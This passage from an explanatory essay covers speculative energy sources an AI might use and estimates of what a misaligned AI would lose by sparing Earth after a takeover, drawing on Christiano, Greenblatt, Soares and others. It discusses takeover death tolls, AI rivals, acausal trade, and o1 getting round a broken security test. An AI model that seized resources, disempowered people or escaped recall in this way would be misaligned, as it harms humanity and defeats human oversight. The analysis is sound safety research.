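That is a hundred times what humanity uses, but only about one per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. It comes from 23 grams of dark matter a second. If the machine could also convert ordinary matter, it could use 23 grams of gravel a second instead and would not need a collector as wide as the planet. At the same density, all the dark matter inside Neptune's orbit weighs only about as much as an asteroid 60 kilometres across, and the asteroid belt contains nearly 9,000 times as much material.

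Dark matter passes through ordinary matter with almost no effect. Physicists have spent years looking for it to strike atoms in underground tanks holding several tonnes of liquid xenon, and have not confirmed a collision. At most about 2 per cent of the dark matter passing through the Earth can be turning into heat inside it, because the Earth's interior gives off about 47 TW of heat, and radioactivity and heat left over from the planet's formation can explain most of that.

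An AI would need an unknown interaction to do much better than known physics allows. If it found one and used the full 2,000 TW on Earth, the heat would warm the planet by slightly more than a degree, even though humans had no use for the fuel.

### Energy from the expansion of the universe

In *Mining Energy in an Expanding Universe* (1995), the astrophysicist Edward Harrison proposed drawing energy from the expansion of space, which moves distant galaxies apart. If a long string joined two distant objects, the expansion would pull on it, and that pull could turn a generator, much as a fish running with the line turns a reel. Harrison argued that this energy would be new, because it had not previously existed in any identifiable form.

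This may not breach conservation of energy, because the law is less clear for the universe as a whole. Light from distant galaxies loses energy as expanding space stretches it, and nothing identifiable gains that energy. Physicists have no generally accepted way to add up the total energy of an expanding universe. Within any small region, such as a laboratory or a power station, energy still balances exactly.

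According to a forum discussion, *Mining the Universe's expansion?*, Harrison found that the supply would be limited if the expansion slowed down and potentially unlimited if it sped up, as it is doing. The same discussion reports a physicist's objection that this would amount to perpetual motion. A commenter elsewhere, in *Timeline for Energy extraction from universe expansion?*, denies that a single mass on a tether could yield infinite energy. These are informal sources, but a standard calculation supports them. In a universe that contained only dark energy, slowly letting out a mass m to a distance r would yield:

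E = mc²(1 − √(1 − r²/R²))

Here R is the distance beyond which nothing can return, about 17.5 billion light years. The yield cannot exceed mc², the mass-energy of the object on the string. At a billion light years, the yield is only 0.16 per cent of mc², less than twice what the same mass of uranium releases in a reactor.

The string is a worse problem, because the expansion pulls on it too. A thread of graphene, one of the strongest materials ever measured, would snap under this pull at a length of about 600,000 light years, a quarter of the distance to the Andromeda galaxy. Over distances that short, the gravity of galaxies overwhelms the expansion. An untapered string a billion light years long would need to be more than two million times as strong for its weight as graphene. The wait would also be long, because the expansion increases the distance between galaxies by only about 7 per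 cent every billion years.

The accelerating expansion also produces faint radiation at 3 × 10⁻³⁰ K, the final temperature that the aestivation theory relies on. *Cosmic cable* (2019) cites work by the physicist Paul Davies showing that collecting this radiation would be futile.

### New universes and the transcension hypothesis

If this universe runs short of energy, an AI might try to use another. Prospect's *Escape from the universe* argues that no known law of physics forbids an advanced civilisation from leaving a dying universe for a new one. In the 1980s the physicists Edward Farhi and Alan Guth studied how someone might make a new universe in a laboratory. By common estimates, this would take only a few grams or kilograms of mass-energy, squeezed to more than 10⁵⁰ times the density of an atomic nucleus.

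The new universe would make its own space as it grew and take none from ours. From outside it would look like a tiny black hole that soon evaporated. It would be ideal for humans if an AI moved into it. But no known process would carry energy back out, so it could not power an AI that stayed. Farhi and Guth also found that, without quantum effects, the process would have to begin from a singularity, a point where known physics breaks down. Physicists have not settled whether quantum effects could remove this requirement. The stars will shine for trillions of years, so an AI would have little need to leave soon.

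The American futurist John Smart offers a reason why an AI might go anyway. His *transcension hypothesis*, published in 2012, starts from the observation that each new kind of system, from living cells to brains to computer chips, has packed more activity into less space and worked faster than the last. According to the abstract reproduced in 33rd Square's *The Transcension Hypothesis* (2012), he expects the trend to end in "a black-hole-like destination". He suggests that black holes may be ideal for computing, for harvesting energy and, because time passes more slowly near them, for travelling into the future. In *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021), Smart still describes the idea as a possible fate of advanced intelligence everywhere.

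The hypothesis would explain why astronomers see no sign of advanced civilisations, as Universe Today's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox XI* discusses. It also predicts that signs of life on a planet should vanish once its inhabitants reach this stage, which telescopes might one day test. For humans, it is one of the most hopeful versions of the argument from unknown physics, because it gives the AI a reason to shrink and leave everything else alone.

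The trend does not support that hope very well. Engineers have been shrinking transistors for more than 60 years, but in that time computers have gone from using a negligible share of the world's electricity to filling data centres that draw 55 GW. A dense computer can also use a great deal of matter. If the whole Earth collapsed into a black hole, the hole would be less than two centimetres across. The information a black hole can hold rises with the square of its mass, so merging two equal holes doubles their total capacity. An AI that wanted a black-hole computer would therefore have a strong reason to keep adding matter to it, and the Earth would be a nearby source.

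The hypothesis also has to hold for nearly every AI. Smart's abstract describes civilisations that stay in ordinary space as "developmental failures", but failing in this sense would not stop them from expanding. If 99 out of 100 AIs withdrew into black holes, the remaining one would determine what happened to the Earth.

Nobody knows whether anything could keep computing inside a black hole, either. In an article published by IEET, Smart says that the fate of information in black holes may be "critical to our long-term survival". The lack of observed Dyson spheres fits his idea but is only weak evidence for it.

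### Is the physics of everyday matter complete?

The physicist Sean Carroll argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021) that physicists already know all the basic laws that govern ordinary matter in everyday conditions. His argument depends on modern theories called *effective field theories*. Such a theory describes what happens up to a certain energy without requiring knowledge of what happens above it, and it specifies the range in which it should work. Once experiments have tested it throughout that range, discoveries elsewhere should not overturn it there.

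The theory he has in mind combines Einstein's account of gravity with the Standard Model, which describes all the known particles and the other forces. To change how ordinary matter behaves, an undiscovered particle would have to interact with atoms. But quantum theory links a particle's chance of bouncing off an electron to the chance that a colliding electron and positron create such particles. A light particle that interacted noticeably with atoms would therefore have appeared in accelerators long ago. Any particle still undiscovered must be too heavy, too short-lived or too weakly interacting to affect daily life.

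The energies involved make Carroll's argument persuasive. Chemical reactions release a few electronvolts per atom and nuclear reactions release millions. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, the most powerful accelerator in the world, collides protons at more than 13 trillion electronvolts. The argument makes it very unlikely that a device could get energy from ordinary materials through an unknown force.

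Carroll's argument leaves more room for unknown physics under extreme conditions, because he does not claim that physicists understand dark matter, the early universe or the inside of a black hole. An AI might also make or find a particle that ordinary matter does not contain. Some theories predict *magnetic monopoles*, heavy particles with only one magnetic pole, which could make protons decay on contact. One monopole might destroy many protons without being used up, releasing nearly all their mass-energy. It would convert matter into energy as a small black hole would, without the difficulty of feeding matter into one. Physicists have searched for monopoles for decades without finding any.

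The usual reply to Carroll is based on the history of nuclear energy. In 1890 nobody foresaw it, because nobody knew that atoms had nuclei. Ernest Rutherford discovered the nucleus, but even in 1933, nine years before the first reactor started, he said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine".

Rutherford was wrong about engineering. He knew that nuclear reactions release energy, but the particle beams of his day hit so few nuclei that they used far more energy than the reactions released. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who read a report of the speech, soon thought of a chain reaction, in which each reaction sets off the next. An AI could surprise today's experts in the same way by finding a practical route to energy that they already know exists, and Carroll's argument doesn't make this unlikely.

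Physicists in 1890 did not know about nuclear energy, and this is the strongest support for expecting another undiscovered source. It is a good reason to expect new physics but a weaker reason to expect a new fuel, because physicists then knew much less about ordinary matter than they do now. They had no theory of the inside of an atom and had never tested matter at nuclear energies. They also had evidence that something was missing, because they calculated that gravity could have kept the Sun shining for only tens of millions of years, while geologists thought the Earth was much older. Today's great puzzles, such as dark matter and dark energy, concern things that barely affect ordinary matter.

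Nuclear energy also obeys the older laws. When some radioactive decays seemed to lose energy, Niels Bohr considered giving up conservation of energy. Wolfgang Pauli proposed in 1930 that an unseen particle carried the energy away, and experimenters detected that particle, the neutrino, in 1956. The second law of thermodynamics still applies too. A nuclear power station turns about a third of its heat into electricity and releases the rest into a river, the sea or the air, much as a coal plant does.

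### What AI has contributed to physics

AI has become very good at working out what known theories imply. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test of 50 theoretical physics problems, each of which takes a leading researcher about a day. The physicists who set them had never published the answers, so no model could have memorised them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to solve nearly 90 per cent. When the organisers gave it the official solutions, it identified mistakes in several of them, and its true score was 49 out of 50. Computing cost less than $3 per correct answer on average.

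The most prominent result of the year came in October 2026, when OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, the kind of theory that describes every known force except gravity. "Existence" here means that the mathematics is free of contradictions without any approximations. *Yang-Mills Exists* (4gravitons, 2026) explains that physicists had long used the theory successfully with well-tested approximations and had little practical need for the proof.

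The proof runs to 1,147 pages in natural language, and a computer checked a separate version written in code. Five physicists then examined whether the code proved what OpenAI had claimed. In their statement of 25 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), they report that the original theorem was "a bit too weak". The proof passed the stronger tests they devised, but they add that it does not properly credit the earlier work it relies on.

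The mathematician Peter Woit argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official statement of the prize problem specifically excludes this weak kind of existence. OpenAI also claimed a proof for a "unified completion of the Standard Model". Woit replies in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the theory has no Higgs field, the part of the Standard Model that gives many particles their mass. Edward Witten, who helped write the problem statement, called the proof a "very important milestone" but thought it unlikely to change how physicists work, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. On either view, the proof adds no new law of nature, because it concerns equations that Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down in 1954.

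AI also helps with experiments. Physicists have long used machine learning to search data from accelerators and telescopes. *AI Is Inventing Physics Experiments Humans Never Even Imagined* (Leong, 2026) reports that AI has designed experimental layouts that outperform human ones.

The closest thing to a new law is a theory of quantum gravity that the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published on 25 November after long work with GPT-6 Astra. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that it gives finite answers where earlier calculations gave infinities and reproduces the known formula for black hole entropy. The theory covers only empty space, and no experiment has tested it. Other physicists' reactions were mixed. By early December 2026, no AI had led a major discovery in physics, according to *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese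 news site 虎嗅网.

A better AI may not close this gap by reasoning alone. A New York Times article reprinted in 聯合新聞網's *紐時賞析／AI已顛覆數學界 下一個會是物理學嗎* points out that several theories can fit everything physicists have measured so far, and only new observations can show which is right. Those observations may require enormous machines. Many physicists suspect that the forces other than gravity merge at about a trillion times the energy of the LHC's beams. A ring that reached this energy with the LHC's magnets would be about four light years in circumference. An AI might find a cleverer test, but it would probably have to use a lot of ordinary energy and material before it had a new source of either.

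Judging by the record so far, a discovery like Szilard's is more likely than one like radioactivity. An AI that can work through every consequence of the known laws of physics might well find an overlooked way to release energy, but that method would still obey those laws, including the ones about heat.

### What a new source would leave unsolved

Suppose an AI invented a box that produced a gigawatt of electricity from something no human could ever use. The AI would not compete with humans for that source, but it would still compete with them over how much heat can be released on Earth. By the simple formula, running 1.7 million boxes on Earth would warm the planet by about a degree. For the same warming, the boxes would allow 2.5 times as much computing as fusion plants at 40 per cent efficiency. If the world's data centres switched to the boxes and doubled their power every year, they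 would be running 1.7 million of them in 15 years.

The AI would also need computers to plug into the boxes. Chips cost a data centre far more than electricity does, so free power would barely reduce the competition for memory and processors, and might increase it by making more data centres worth building. The boxes might also need rare materials, which human industry may want too. Nobody can know which materials before the discovery.

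With enough energy, an AI could in principle make its own matter. But making a kilogram takes at least 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and known processes take twice that because they also make an equal amount of antimatter. Lifting a kilogram of rock off the Earth takes about 60 million joules, nearly three billion times less than making a kilogram by known processes, so even an AI with abundant energy would prefer to mine.

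Abundant energy would make distant asteroids easier to reach, which could help spare the Earth, but it would also make the Earth easier to take apart. Pulling the planet apart against its own gravity would take 2.5 × 10³² joules, about as much as the Sun emits in a week. Any source powerful enough to replace the Sun as an AI's energy source could supply that much. Whether the AI then took anything more from the Earth would depend on its goals.

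An exception to the second law would change much more than a new fuel. A data centre could turn its waste heat back into electricity and use the same energy again and again, so it would need neither a steady supply nor a place to put the heat. In 1867 the Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being that could do this by sorting fast molecules from slow ones. The scheme fails, and nobody has found a way around the problem. The being has to remember what it has seen, and Landauer's work on computers revealed that erasing that memory takes at least as much energy as the sorting gains.

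A new heat sink would be almost as useful on Earth. It might consist of particles that carried heat straight through the ground and the air into space. Neutrinos carry away about 99 per cent of the energy released in some exploding stars, but matter at ordinary temperatures emits hardly any of them. An undiscovered particle might do better, but if it easily carried heat away from ordinary matter, it would also have been cooling the Sun and other stars, making them burn their fuel faster. The ages and brightness of stars are consistent with very little extra cooling of this kind, so an AI would need a process that does not occur inside stars.

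Even a perfect heat sink could harm humans. Overheating is one of the main physical reasons for a very large AI to leave the Earth, and without that limit it could stay and cover the land with machines. A discovery that worked only in deep space would be safer, because an AI would have to leave the Earth to use it.

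## Expansion into space that spares Earth, and what sparing costs

To get more energy than the Sun supplies, an AI would have to send machines to other stars, and eventually to other galaxies. Earth would hardly be in the way. Suppose the AI launches a probe from close to the Sun, and Earth lies exactly between the probe and its target. To stay outside the Moon's orbit, the probe has to be 384,400 kilometres to one side by the time it reaches Earth's distance from the Sun, 149.6 million kilometres. By Pythagoras, this detour adds about 500 kilometres to the journey, or 0.0016 seconds at nearly the speed of light. Only about one launch direction in 600,000 needs the detour.

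An AI that left humans the whole solar system would give up very little in the long run, because the galaxies it could still reach contain between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. The solar system matters most at the start, when the AI has nowhere else to build. The *cost of sparing* is the share of its eventual resources that an AI would give up by keeping humans, or Earth, intact. This cost depends mainly on how long sparing them would delay the AI and how much it would lose by leaving late.

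### What an AI loses by leaving late

Because the expansion of space is speeding up, light that leaves Earth today will never reach the most distant galaxies. The *reachable universe* is the region that something leaving now could still reach at or below the speed of light. Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) calculates that it has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of those observable from Earth.

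Ord, a philosopher, calculates the radius by subtraction. Light emitted at the Big Bang could eventually reach galaxies that are now 62.9 billion light years away. It has already covered 46.4 billion light years of that distance, which leaves 16.5 billion for anything that sets out today.

The radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share of the reachable universe lost each year is three times the share by which the radius shrinks:

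3 × 1/(16.5 billion) = 1/(5.5 billion)

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies a year. The table gives his figures for longer delays. Its first row is the annual loss divided by twelve.

| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost |
|---|---|
| 1 month | one part in 60 billion |
| 1 year | one part in 5 billion |
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
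| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |
| 150 billion years | everything except our own group of 55 galaxies |

Each second of delay puts thousands of stars out of reach. But Ord (2020) argues in *The precipice* that the relative loss is what matters, and that it is small enough for minor improvements to outweigh. He calculates that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft faster by one part in 5 billion. But one part in 15 billion would be enough, because the volume a probe can reach grows with the cube of its speed.

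A slower probe that averages a tenth of the speed of light reaches a tenth as far, and so a thousandth as many galaxies, but a year's delay still puts the same proportion of them, one part in 5 billion, out of reach. Stars also burn fuel while an AI waits, but they lose so little mass by shining that this would matter mainly to an AI that could get energy only from starlight.

All these figures assume that dark energy stays constant, which astronomers now have some reason to doubt. Data from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a survey that maps the expansion of the universe, fit changing dark energy better than constant dark energy when combined with other observations. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Dark Energy in the DESI Era*, caution that researchers still have to separate new physics from systematic errors. Macpherson and Valogiannis (2026), in *On the potential for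 inhomogeneities to mimic an evolving dark energy*, simulated 20 observers in a universe whose dark energy was constant on average. One observer still inferred values consistent with DESI's, because matter was unevenly spread.

If the trend is real and continues, the acceleration could eventually stop, according to *Does Early Dark Energy Absorb the DESI Late-Time Dynamics Signal?* (2026). Ord explains that a permanent end to the acceleration would remove the limit on how many galaxies an AI could reach. The AI would then lose even less by delaying, unless other civilisations were claiming galaxies in the meantime.

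### Keeping Earth, bodies or copies

Paul Christiano researches AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In a comment on the essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, he guesses that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Most of the gain would come from developing faster. An AI that developed as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and he guesses that keeping Earth livable for humans would slow it by "more like a month than a year". A month's delay would lose the AI one part in 60 billion of its resources, which is within his range.

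Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reaches a similar result in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks that keeping humans physically alive would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. His estimates depend on what the AI keeps. The table's last column uses Ord's annual loss to convert between delays and shares.

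| What the AI keeps | Greenblatt's estimate | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, with its oceans and living things | probably less than a billionth of resources | less than 5 years' delay |
| Human bodies, perhaps in shelters | probably less than a month's delay | less than one part in 60 billion |
| Uploads only | about a trillionth of resources, possibly less | about 2 days' delay |

The estimate for Earth looks reasonable. To keep warming to one degree, an AI would have to limit the heat it releases on Earth to about 1,700 TW, roughly four doublings below the level that might start the oceans boiling. If its industry doubled every year and could grow only on Earth, stopping at that limit would delay its growth by about four years. Growing in space at the same time would shorten the delay. Leaving Earth's rock alone would at most halve the solid material available in the inner solar system,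 so the AI would lose at most one more doubling.

An AI would give up less by keeping people alive in shelters than by sparing Earth, because it could still boil the oceans and destroy everything living outside the shelters. Moving 8 billion people in a month would require moving about 270 million a day, roughly 20 times as many as the world's airlines carry, though the shelters could be close to people's homes. By the time the AI's industry threatened the oceans, it would be using about 1,500 times as much energy as humanity does now. If its output grew in proportion, it could build in a month what today's industry would take 125 years to build. Lighting indoor farms for everyone might take a few hundred terawatts, or about a trillionth of the Sun's output.

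An *upload* would be a copy of a person's mind, made by scanning the brain and running the result on a computer. Nobody can make one today, and philosophers disagree about whether the copy would be the same person, or conscious at all. Greenblatt counts an upload as a death unless the person consents or would accept it on reflection. The lowest estimates of what sparing people would take rely on uploads, so they do not describe an AI that leaves people alone.

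### Why an indifferent AI would take both

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that an AI indifferent to humans doesn't have to choose between Earth's energy and the much larger supply elsewhere. It can harvest both the Sun and Earth, as long as Earth yields more energy than it takes to collect. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of the biosphere releases about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area.

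That is about right for land. By common estimates, living things contain roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning them all would release around 2 × 10²² joules, or about 32 years of present world energy use. That would be a large gain for an AI still confined to Earth, but almost nothing for one with a complete Dyson swarm, because the Sun emits that much energy in a twenty-thousandth of a second. Christiano calls the gain a rounding error. This does not refute Soares's argument, since an AI with no reason to leave Earth alone would take even a tiny gain.

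Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, makes the same point about money in MIRI's essay on sunlight. His example is Bernard Arnault, a French businessman whose $170 billion fortune is no reason to expect him to spend $77 on a goal he does not have. Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted, but so could a much poorer person. Even if he gave his money away at random in gifts of $77, he would run out after 2.2 billion gifts, and $77 has far more possible uses than that.

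The example shows that wealth alone does not make anyone generous. It leaves open whether an AI would have some other reason to give, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. On the same scale, Greenblatt's estimates come to less than $170 for Earth, less than $3 for human bodies and 17 cents for uploads. A lower price could persuade a donor who cares slightly about the cause, but not one who doesn't care at all.

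Yudkowsky also has to explain why any AI would want all the sunlight. He argues that if an AI escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, its makers would call it a failure and build another. Hard problems take persistence, so companies train their systems to persist. His example is OpenAI's o1, which took a computer security test in 2024. The machine it was supposed to break into had failed to start, so o1 found a flaw in the test system, started the machine itself and had it print the answer. This is good evidence of persistence but weaker evidence that an AI would want unlimited resources, since o1 needed nothing more once it had the answer. Yudkowsky adds that even a lazy AI might build an ambitious one to do its work.

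### Comparative advantage

If an AI would not give humans sunlight, perhaps humans could work to buy it. In 1817 the economist David Ricardo explained how two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Economists call this the law of *comparative advantage*. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two invented countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Hours for 10 hot dogs | Hours for 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
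|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania. In the time it takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns, while Sylvania could make only 1.5. Sylvania therefore gives up fewer buns for each hot dog it makes, and both countries gain if they trade one hot dog for two buns. Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they exchange 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Each ends up with 30 buns and 30 hot dogs. Compared with making all of these itself, Sylvania saves five hours of work and Freedonia saves one.

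This calculation compares trading with not trading, and assumes that Sylvania keeps its land and people either way. It leaves out the possibility that Freedonia takes the land and builds its own bakeries there. Yudkowsky points out that comparative advantage did not ensure Europeans would gain more by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land. It also did not save horses once their work was worth less than their hay. By common estimates, the number of horses in the United States fell from over 20 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. Soares thinks that many cows survive only because people cannot yet turn the same matter into something more useful.

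The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. Solar panels covering that area would generate around 80 kilowatts, enough to run 40 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. To keep the land through trade alone, a person would have to produce more value for the AI than the 40 chips would, after subtracting the cost of the chips and panels. The high price of AI chips gives humans some protection now, but it would protect them less if automated factories made chips cheap. Humans would still have a comparative advantage in something, but their earnings might not cover the price of food.

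### Whether slight concern would be enough

Christiano argues in his reply to Soares that sparing humans would take so little of an AI's resources that even a tiny preference about humans would outweigh anything it could gain by taking theirs. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. He expects most societies would pay much more than that for many causes, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. Because preferences form in messy ways, he sees many routes by which an AI might come to care slightly about the civilisation that built it. He could accept a 50 per cent chance that it would, but considers 10 per cent too low.

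But slight concern can mean placing a small fixed value on each human life or setting aside a small share of one's resources for humans. A reader who commented on Redwood Research's post imagined an AI with the first kind, which counts each human death as a loss of 1 and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. This AI would give up 8 million stars to save 8 billion people. Even on the lowest estimate of the number of stars, it would lose that many by leaving about 20 minutes late, so it would not wait a month, although the reader supposed that it would slow its expansion to save them. An AI that set aside a billionth of whatever it had could wait about five years for that share, and this second kind of concern is the one Greenblatt has in mind.

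Other minds might also reward an AI for keeping humans alive. The AI might meet, or expect to meet, aliens who valued humans. It might also engage in *acausal trade*, in which parties cooperate without ever being able to communicate, because each can predict what the other would do. For example, Christiano suggests that other civilisations could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated their makers, and reward those that behave kindly. An AI that could not rule out being in such a simulation might spare humans just in case.

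Soares finds most of these ideas implausible, though he grants that an AI might sell stored copies of human brains to aliens. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that an AI would have at least a slight motive, from any source, to keep humans alive. The reader with the 20-minute AI put the chance that an AI would care "even a little bit" at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, and nobody has evidence that could settle the disagreement.

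Soares's main answer is that an AI's slight concern for humans might not take a form that they would want. People who preserved a wilderness might also redesign its animals to stop them suffering. An AI that cared about humans in this way might keep an altered imitation of humanity, which he would count as killing the people alive now. He thinks making an AI care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. Humans' treatment of animals supports both sides, since people protect some wolves in national parks but have bred the descendants of others into pugs.

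### Guesses about who would survive

Greenblatt's probabilities are guesses, and he calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative. The probabilities apply only if AIs with goals their developers did not intend have already seized effectively all power. He gives an 85 per cent chance that the AIs would have slight concern for humans and about a 20 per cent chance that some obstacle would make such concern insufficient, so the chance that it exists and is enough is roughly 70 per cent. He also gives a 30 per cent chance of much stronger concern, to which the AIs would devote more than a thousandth of their resources.

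| Cause of death | Chance of human extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die, including extinction |
| An AI that actively wants to kill or transform people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths, including extinction |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% | about a quarter of people die on average |

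Combining these, he estimates about a 25 per cent chance of extinction and an average death toll of about half of humanity. Christiano puts the chance of billions of deaths after an AI takeover at around 50 per cent.

The researcher John Clark Levin objects that humans would fight back. He expects that people would resist desperately if they saw their oceans about to boil, and that the AI would either lose early or exterminate them to remove the threat. For billions to die as a side effect while the rest survived, the AI would have to care enough to keep some people alive but not enough to avoid killing the others. Levin compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though around half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. His estimates imply that if an AI took over, about 89 per cent of people would die.

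His objection is convincing for an AI only slightly stronger than humanity. A much stronger one could disarm people without killing them, perhaps before most of them knew there was anything to resist. But even a plan to save humans could start a war, because an AI trying to move 8 billion people into shelters within a month would look much like one rounding them up to kill them.

### When a small cost becomes large

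The low estimates apply to an AI that has already defeated its rivals and can wait. An AI that still has rivals could lose far more by waiting. Suppose two rival AIs control equally large industries that double every eight months, and one pauses for a month to protect humans. Its industry ends up 8 per cent smaller than the other's. That gap is about five billion times as large as the share of the reachable universe that a lone AI would lose in a month, and in a war it might decide which AI survived.

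For this reason, Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover. A few days' head start would barely benefit AIs as a group, but it could give one of them a much larger share of resources. The rivals could avoid conflict by agreeing to slow down together, but a commenter on Soares's essay points out that they might divide the universe among themselves and forget to include humans in the negotiations. Another notes that colonial powers fought each other constantly and still overpowered the people whose land they took. Soares expects one AI to gain a decisive lead before any long fight over resources. That AI would still give up little by sparing Earth, but whether it did so would depend on its goals.

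Impatience has a similar effect. An investor who discounts the future by 3 per cent a year loses about a quarter of one per cent by waiting a month. An AI with this discount rate would lose about 150 million times as much from the same delay as a perfectly patient AI would. Greenblatt thinks slight concern for humans might not be enough to make an AI spare Earth once the AI loses much more than one part in a million by waiting a month, which takes a discount rate of only slightly over 0.001 per cent a year. He adds that impatient AIs would have less to gain from taking over and would be more willing to make deals with humans.

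How much an AI would give up by sparing Earth also depends on which resources it values. An AI that cared only about what it could build near the Sun would give up a lot, because it would want the planet's rock and metal. Christiano mentions the possibility of an AI that specifically wants to turn Earth into a giant data centre.

Humans might also be dangerous to an AI even if they had nothing it wanted. Soares argues that people who had just built one superintelligence could build another. He thinks the first would find it easier to take humans apart than to monitor them all or protect its machines from whatever they built next. A commenter replies that even several superintelligent guards per person would use few resources compared with feeding that person. Christiano agrees that a powerful AI could protect itself from humans with less than a trillionth of its resources.

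That reply depends on the AI having robots and factories everywhere. A weaker AI might find threats or mass killing the surest way to win. An AI therefore gives up the most by sparing humans while it still shares Earth with them, and the least once it no longer needs the planet.

An AI might also fail to spare Earth, even if doing so took few resources, because it never got around to it. Greenblatt notes that human organisations are very bad at tiny, cheap tasks unrelated to their main work. He thinks an AI could have the same failing, but that this is unlikely.

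### Human claims on space

An AI could leave Earth intact and still take everything else, including space that humans might later want. A billionth of the reachable universe is about 20 galaxies. A trillionth is a fiftieth of one galaxy, or a billion stars on the lowest estimate, which is one star for every eight people alive. An equal division of the whole reachable universe would give each person more than 100 billion stars.

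An AI generous enough to wait five years for Earth's sake could therefore give humans 20 galaxies instead without losing any more. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI could leave humans a small share of resources at little loss to itself, without confining them to the solar system or to primitive technology. Soares thinks humans would be unlikely to survive under such confinement. He cares mostly about the future of the wider universe, and says the difference between oblivion and a small future on "a spare asteroid-turned-computer" matters little by comparison. A critic in the same discussion replies that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Greenblatt expects that even if humans survived a takeover, they would lose their power and the future would probably be much worse.

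By Ord's figures, humans with no rivals could wait a million years before leaving Earth and lose only 0.02 per cent of the reachable universe. But if an AI was already expanding, humans who waited that long might find no unoccupied stars in the galaxy. Probes travelling at half the speed of light would reach the nearest star in less than nine years and could cross the Milky Way in about 200,000 years.

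Existing law gives humans little protection against losing space resources to AI. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim sovereignty over the Moon, the planets or the asteroids, but it does not reserve any part of them for humans. Since 2015, United States law has allowed American citizens and companies to own the resources they extract in space. Under these rules, companies run mostly by AI could use up the best asteroids without anyone deciding that humans should give them up.

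Humans would need to agree on their share, and on how to enforce it, before the first self-copying probes left. A recall signal sent a year after launch would take 99 years to reach probes travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light.
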